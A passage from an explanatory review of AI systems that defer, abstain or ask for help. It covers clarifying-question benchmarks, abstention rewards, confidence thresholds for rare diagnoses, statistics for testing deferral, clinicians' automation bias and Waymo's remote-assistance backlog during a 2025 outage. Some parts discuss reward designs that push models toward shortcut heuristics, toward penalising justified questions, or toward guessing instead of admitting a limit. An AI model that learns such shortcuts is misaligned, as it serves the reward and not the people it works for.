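| Software | 4% | 12% | 21% | 1%, 7% |

Training clearly improved the questions. The evidence that it improved the work is weaker because the gains amount to only a few tasks. With 30 test tasks, the pass rates correspond to roughly three SQL tasks before training and seven after, and to no software tasks before and two after.

In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) call the transfer between domains their most important finding. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve, rather than rules specific to SQL or software. The transfer rules out the simplest alternative, that the model only memorised which database terms tend to be undefined. But training on the other domain produced less than half the gain that training on the same domain did.

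Besides uncertainty, the two domains also share the same ask tool, the same simulated human and the same three types of blocker, with several blockers in every task. A model that had learned only "each task hides a few gaps, so ask a specific question about anything vague" would improve in both. The low starting score on software leaves plenty of room for that kind of improvement. Separating the two explanations would require testing the trained model on tasks without blockers, where it should ask no questions. Training included no such tasks, although the penalty for irrelevant questions gave the model some reason to hold back.

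The reward also covers only the gaps that the annotators planted. If the agent asks about a real problem that isn't on the list, it gets the reply "irrelevant question" and loses 0.1, so training discourages justified questions. Every blocker has an exact answer that lets the agent finish the task, so the benchmark includes no case like a carton that nobody should pack.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

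Two other projects from 2026 reward models for declining questions with missing information. *Abstain-R1* starts with a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, and first trains it to imitate 4,600 examples written by a stronger model, some of which abstain. Reinforcement learning then uses a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards are:

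| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3, or 1 if it also explains what is missing |

The experiments compare this training with prompting, with more imitation, and with altered versions of the reward and data:

| Version | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Answerable questions right |
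|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Original model with five worked examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| More imitation, no reinforcement learning | 78.4% | 24.1% | 47.1% |
| Full method | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| No unanswerable training questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

The original model abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Imitation taught it to abstain more often than the full method did, but rewards led to fewer needless abstentions and more right answers. In the last row, the model trained without unanswerable questions nearly always answered, which is the clearest evidence that the training cases matter. The full method's gains were smaller on two benchmarks not used in training, where abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%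 and from 82.3% to 91.4%.

This reward teaches a model to notice missing information, but not to recognise the limits of its competence. If a question has an answer that the model has no chance of finding, a guess scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1. A similar reward would teach the packing arm to call someone when its camera view was blocked, but to keep fumbling with the stiff flap.

The SURE reward, from *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, also discourages a model from continuing to reason after it has noticed a gap. Reasoning models typically needed no more than about a quarter of their written reasoning to identify missing information, then carried on. The reward is

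$$0.5+0.5\,a-0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n},$$

where $a$ is 1 if the model responds correctly and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and $k$ is the first sentence that mentions the gap. A model that notices the gap in sentence 5, writes 20 sentences and then abstains earns 0.625. If it stops after sentence 6, it earns about 0.92.

In four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, SURE raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions by an average of 15 or 18 percentage points (the paper gives both figures). It also shortened the models' reasoning by 44% and lowered their accuracy on answerable questions by about three points. A reward for correct responses alone also increased abstention and lowered accuracy by two points, so the main benefit of SURE's extra reward term is shorter reasoning. Training with either reward used data in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable,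 and a prompt that warned the model that information might be missing.

### Confidence on rare cases

A threshold requires accurate confidence estimates even for the kinds of case that are rarest in the data. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,000 records of patients with rare diseases. Each system ranked possible diagnoses based on findings such as seizures or short stature, and could then endorse its first choice or leave the case for review.

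A simple count limits what any confidence score can do here. If a system is right on a share $p$ of all cases and endorses its first choice in a share $c$, its accuracy on the endorsed cases is at most

$$\min\left(1,\frac{p}{c}\right).$$

The best of eight small language models was right on 4.6% of ultra-rare cases. In 1,000 such cases it would give 46 right answers, so if it endorsed 100 of its diagnoses, at most 46% of those could be right, even if it could identify every mistake. Raising that limit would take a more accurate model, because a better deferral rule can't add right answers.

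Exomiser, a tool that clinicians use, did better. Using only the patients' findings, without genetic data, it was right on 13.3% of 939 ultra-rare cases. Jiang and colleagues then endorsed its first choice only when that choice had a clear lead over the second. In the tenth of cases with the largest lead, the first choice was right 29.0% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 18% to 43%. When they instead selected the tenth with the highest top score, accuracy was between 0% and 4.3%, depending on how they broke ties.

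To explain the difference, they split the score of diagnosis $d$ for patient $x$ into two parts:

$$s(d\mid x)=b(x)+r(d\mid x).$$

The first part, $b(x)$, is the same for every diagnosis on that patient's list, and the second is specific to the diagnosis. The highest score may therefore be high only because $b(x)$ is high. Subtracting the second-highest score from the highest removes $b(x)$ and leaves the difference between the diagnosis-specific parts.

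An accuracy of 29% is still too low for most purposes. By the threshold rule, endorsing those diagnoses is worthwhile only if a wrong one does less than 0.41 times as much harm as a right one does good. Jiang and colleagues' own ranking method was right in 74% to 81% of the tenth of cases where it was most confident, depending on the set of cases. However, some of the disease profiles it relies on may come from the same publications as the test patients. Its accuracy on all ultra-rare cases ranged from 5.2% to 25.6%, depending on how strictly they corrected for this possible overlap.

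A clear lead also doesn't mean the right answer is on the list. In a separate test of document search, Jiang and colleagues removed the relevant documents for some queries. The lead was the worst of three signals for detecting that no relevant document remained, because it cancels the shared part, which carries some of that information. Likewise, when an arm chooses among packing movements, one movement could have a clear lead even if none of them suits the carton.

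The lead can also cause needless deferrals. Their method endorsed no diagnosis for the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, although its first choice was right for 19.4% of them, compared with 24.0% of patients with eight to eleven findings.

Checking a deferral threshold for a rare group requires labelled cases from that group. The error rate that conformal thresholds are meant to guarantee did not hold for diseases absent from the data used to set them. Jiang and colleagues estimate that certifying 80% accuracy on the most confident tenth of predictions would take about 26,600 ultra-rare cases, more than five times the 4,780 in the collection they used.

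## Testing deferral and counting its cost in use

Rare cases make a system hard to test as well as hard to train. The usual way to test a learned model is to set aside a random part of the recordings, train the model on the rest, and measure its performance on the part set aside. A packing arm that never calls for help can still get an almost perfect score on that test, because it matches the worker's actions on nearly all the other steps.

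### Why a random split hides the gaps

In the record of 10,000 packings with 20 stops, a random tenth contains two stops on average and has a 12% chance of containing none.

A larger record wouldn't solve this, because a random split gives the test set the same gaps as the training set. If nobody recorded an oil-soaked carton, neither set includes one. If a success filter deleted every handover of a torn carton, the test counts packing one as correct. The stops that do appear in the test are often familiar to the arm. Most of the eight jam-lamp stops would land in the training set, so the test would mainly check whether the arm recognises a lamp it has already seen.

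### Better test cases

One remedy is to hold out a whole kind of case. The team removes all eight jam-lamp stops from the training data, and from the data that sets any alarm threshold, then tests the arm on them. The team repeats this for each kind of stop. If the arm calls someone about a leaking bottle after training without any leaks, it has learned something more general than a list of known problems. But someone has to decide what counts as a kind, and the team can hold out only kinds it has examples of.

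A team can also plant faults. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) describes 90 trials on a real robot in which the researchers shifted either the gripper or the target object. The robot succeeded in 61.1% of trials with a recovery method tuned on real-world examples, compared with 55.6% before the tuning, a difference of five trials. A team that plants a fault knows exactly when the trouble began and can repeat the test. However, these trials measured recovery, and a test of deferral also needs faults that the robot can't fix and has to credit the robot for stopping. Planted faults can also be unusually easy to spot, as they were for Huang and colleagues' surgical detector.

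*AgentAbstain* and Hou and colleagues' matched robot tasks pair each impossible task with a closely matched possible one, so that a system isn't rewarded just for being cautious. For the arm, a pair could be a torn carton and an intact one in the same position under the same light. If the arm stops for 90% of the torn cartons and 5% of the intact ones, and these errors are independent, it handles both cartons correctly in 85.5% of pairs. This score is a good measure of whether the arm can tell the two apart, but it predicts performance in daily use poorly because far fewer than half of the cartons there are torn.

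### Error rate against share of cases handled

Most systems that defer have an adjustable threshold, so a single test result describes only one setting. A curve can show them all. Let $g(x_i)$ be the system's confidence on case $i$, and let $\ell_i$ be 1 if its answer would be wrong and 0 otherwise. If the system handles every case with a confidence of at least $\tau$, the share of the $N$ cases that it handles and its error rate on them are

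$$s(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{g(x_i)\ge\tau\},\qquad e(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{g(x_i)\ge\tau\}\,\ell_i}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{g(x_i)\ge\tau\}}.$$

Plotting $e$ against $s$ for every threshold gives what researchers usually call a risk–coverage curve, where "coverage" means the share of cases handled.

Suppose two arms handling the same ten cartons would each botch three. If we rank the cartons by each arm's confidence, from highest to lowest, arm A's mistakes are in places 7, 9 and 10, and arm B's are in places 1, 5 and 10.

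| Share handled | Error rate, arm A | Error rate, arm B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 60% | 0% | 33% |

Arm A can avoid mistakes by deferring, while arm B's confidence is nearly useless.

The curve depends on the mix of cases. If 20 cartons in 10,000 are hard and the arm fails only on those, its error rate is 0.2% even when it never defers, so the curve looks excellent at every deferral rate. A separate curve for hard cases would show the failures.

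### How many hard cases a test needs

Say the arm gets through a set of hard cases without a missed deferral. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance of this happening in $n$ independent cases is $(1-m)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the team needs enough cases that an arm with a 5% miss rate would have at most a 5% chance of a clean result:

$$0.95^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58.4.$$

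So it takes 59 hard cases with no miss. If hard cases arise once in 500 episodes, the team will meet that many in about 29,500 ordinary episodes on average, but the chance of meeting all 59 by then is only about half. To be 95% sure of meeting them, the team would need about 36,000 episodes.

A single miss raises the requirement to 93 cases. Even a good system can easily fail, since an arm that misses only 2% of hard cases has a 70% chance of missing at least one in 59. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes 299 cases, or about 150,000 episodes.

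The cases also have to be independent and resemble those met in use. Fifty-nine cartons from one water-damaged pallet are closer to one case than to 59. The team could stage 59 tears in an afternoon, but the result would apply only to staged tears. Each kind of case would also need its own 59, because a clean result on a mixture doesn't put a limit on the miss rate for any one kind.

### How many alarms people have to answer

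Suppose a detector catches 90% of hard cases and raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary episodes. In 10,000 episodes with 20 hard cases, it produces

$$0.9\times 20=18\ \text{true alarms}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.05\times 9{,}980=499\ \text{false ones}.$$

Only 18 of the 517 alarms, about 3.5%, are real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.18% for half of the alarms to be real.

The detector can still be worth using. If spoiling an order is fifty times as bad as interrupting someone, as in the earlier packing example, the 18 true alarms save the equivalent of 900 interruptions, which is more than the 517 the detector causes. But that assumes the worker takes every alarm seriously. After dozens of false alarms in a row, the worker may start to pass cartons without checking them. If the worker misses half of the real problems as a result, the saving falls to 450, which is less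 than the 517 interruptions.

### What people do when a system defers

Simulations of deferral often assume that people decide a deferred case as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a system's output even when it is wrong. *Selective prediction* is meant to limit this bias by withholding predictions that could mislead.

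The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of these. They chose which of three treatments to give. Each clinician assessed three patients without AI, then six with it. The study randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's predictions and the other 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of its misleading ones. Three of each clinician's six AI-assisted patients had at least one misleading prediction.

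For the conditions on which the model was misleading, the results were:

| | No AI | Misleading prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level. But clinicians still missed needed treatment as often as when they saw misleading predictions. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error for these patients. They suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it was not. Clinicians may also have thought more readily of the conditions whose predictions they could see.

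The evidence for this shift is moderately strong. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the researchers had chosen diagnosis as the main outcome in advance. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 53% with misleading predictions to 62% when they were withheld, almost fully recovering to the 63% seen without AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but this increase wasn't significant. The patients assessed without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison.

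The study's design favored selective prediction in one respect, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which 28 of the model's 135 predictions to withhold. About nine in ten of those were wrong. A real system would have to rely on its own confidence, and would probably withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

Experience with decision-support tools may help. Among clinicians who had never used one in practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher when the AI withheld its predictions than when there was no AI, compared with two points higher among those who had. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups formally.

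### The burden of questions

Some questions take more effort to answer than others, a difference that Ask-F1 ignores. Banerjee, Palempalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Confidence-Aware Failure Recovery Framework for Modular Robot Policies*, take it into account in a robot that picks up food for people who can't feed themselves. The robot has separate components that name a food, find it on the plate, choose between skewering, scooping and twirling, and position the fork. It asks about component $i$ if

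$$c_{\text{expert}}-c_i\ge\lambda q_i,$$

where $c_i$ is its confidence in that component, $c_{\text{expert}}$ is its confidence in the person's answer, $q_i$ is the predicted effort of answering, and $\lambda$ sets how much that effort counts. Naming a food is an easy question, and tapping two points on a screen to position the fork is a hard one.

Ten people without disabilities tried the robot while wearing resistance bands that limited their movement. They reported significantly less mental and physical demand than with a version that asked about everything, and rated the robot as more successful than one that never asked. In a test with ten other people, the researchers planted a fault that made the robot name a random food 90% of the time. Their method did better than a rule of asking about whichever component was least confident. That rule can pick the wrong component when a faulty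 one has fairly high confidence.

Two people who need help with eating, one with multiple sclerosis and one with a spinal cord injury, then tried the robot at home. Both were most satisfied with the version that asked selectively. One said a few more questions on a tablet took little extra effort, but still rated constant asking as harder work. The other was frustrated by the time the robot spent on failed attempts, so asking too little can also be a burden. The study had only two users and short sessions, so it can't show how people would feel after months of daily questions.

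The method also depends on accurate answers. In simulations where the human was often wrong, the robot asked too few questions under the rule that accounts for effort, because an unreliable answer rarely seemed worth the effort. It asked too many under a rule that had it keep asking until it was confident enough.

### When hard cases arrive together

A worker who can handle the average number of calls may still fall behind when many arrive close together. Suppose one worker looks after 50 arms, each packing 20 cartons an hour. At the alarm rate calculated above, the arms call about 52 times an hour. If each call takes a minute, the worker can just keep up. If a damp delivery then doubles the alarm rate, each working arm calls about twice an hour, and the worker's 60 answers an hour can keep only 29 arms running while the other 21 wait.

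On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, a precaution the company introduced early in its deployment. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. The episode is evidence that human help can run short, but it doesn't test imitation training.

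According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities regulator, the first signals failed at around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level, and about 55 minutes later the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total doesn't measure how often cars waited for an answer.

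Waiting cars caused problems for the city. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and one ambulance was stuck for 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

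In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one for every 43 cars, which can be enough when requests are scattered but far too few when a whole district needs help at once. Outsiders can't easily check whether staffing is sufficient, because none of seven self-driving companies told Senator Markey how often their remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

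Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help with dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, told city leaders that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). One human judgement can then replace hundreds of separate answers. But if the general instruction is wrong for a particular junction, perhaps because police are directing traffic there, a car may no longer ask for help.

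Answering requests one at a time can also be wrong. A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free certain cars first. A test that gives each car its own dark junction wouldn't reveal this problem. The 7,000 crossings in one day also aren't 7,000 independent tests, because they all happened during the same power cut.

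The next shared problem may be different. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm, where an instruction about dark traffic lights wouldn't have helped them (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).
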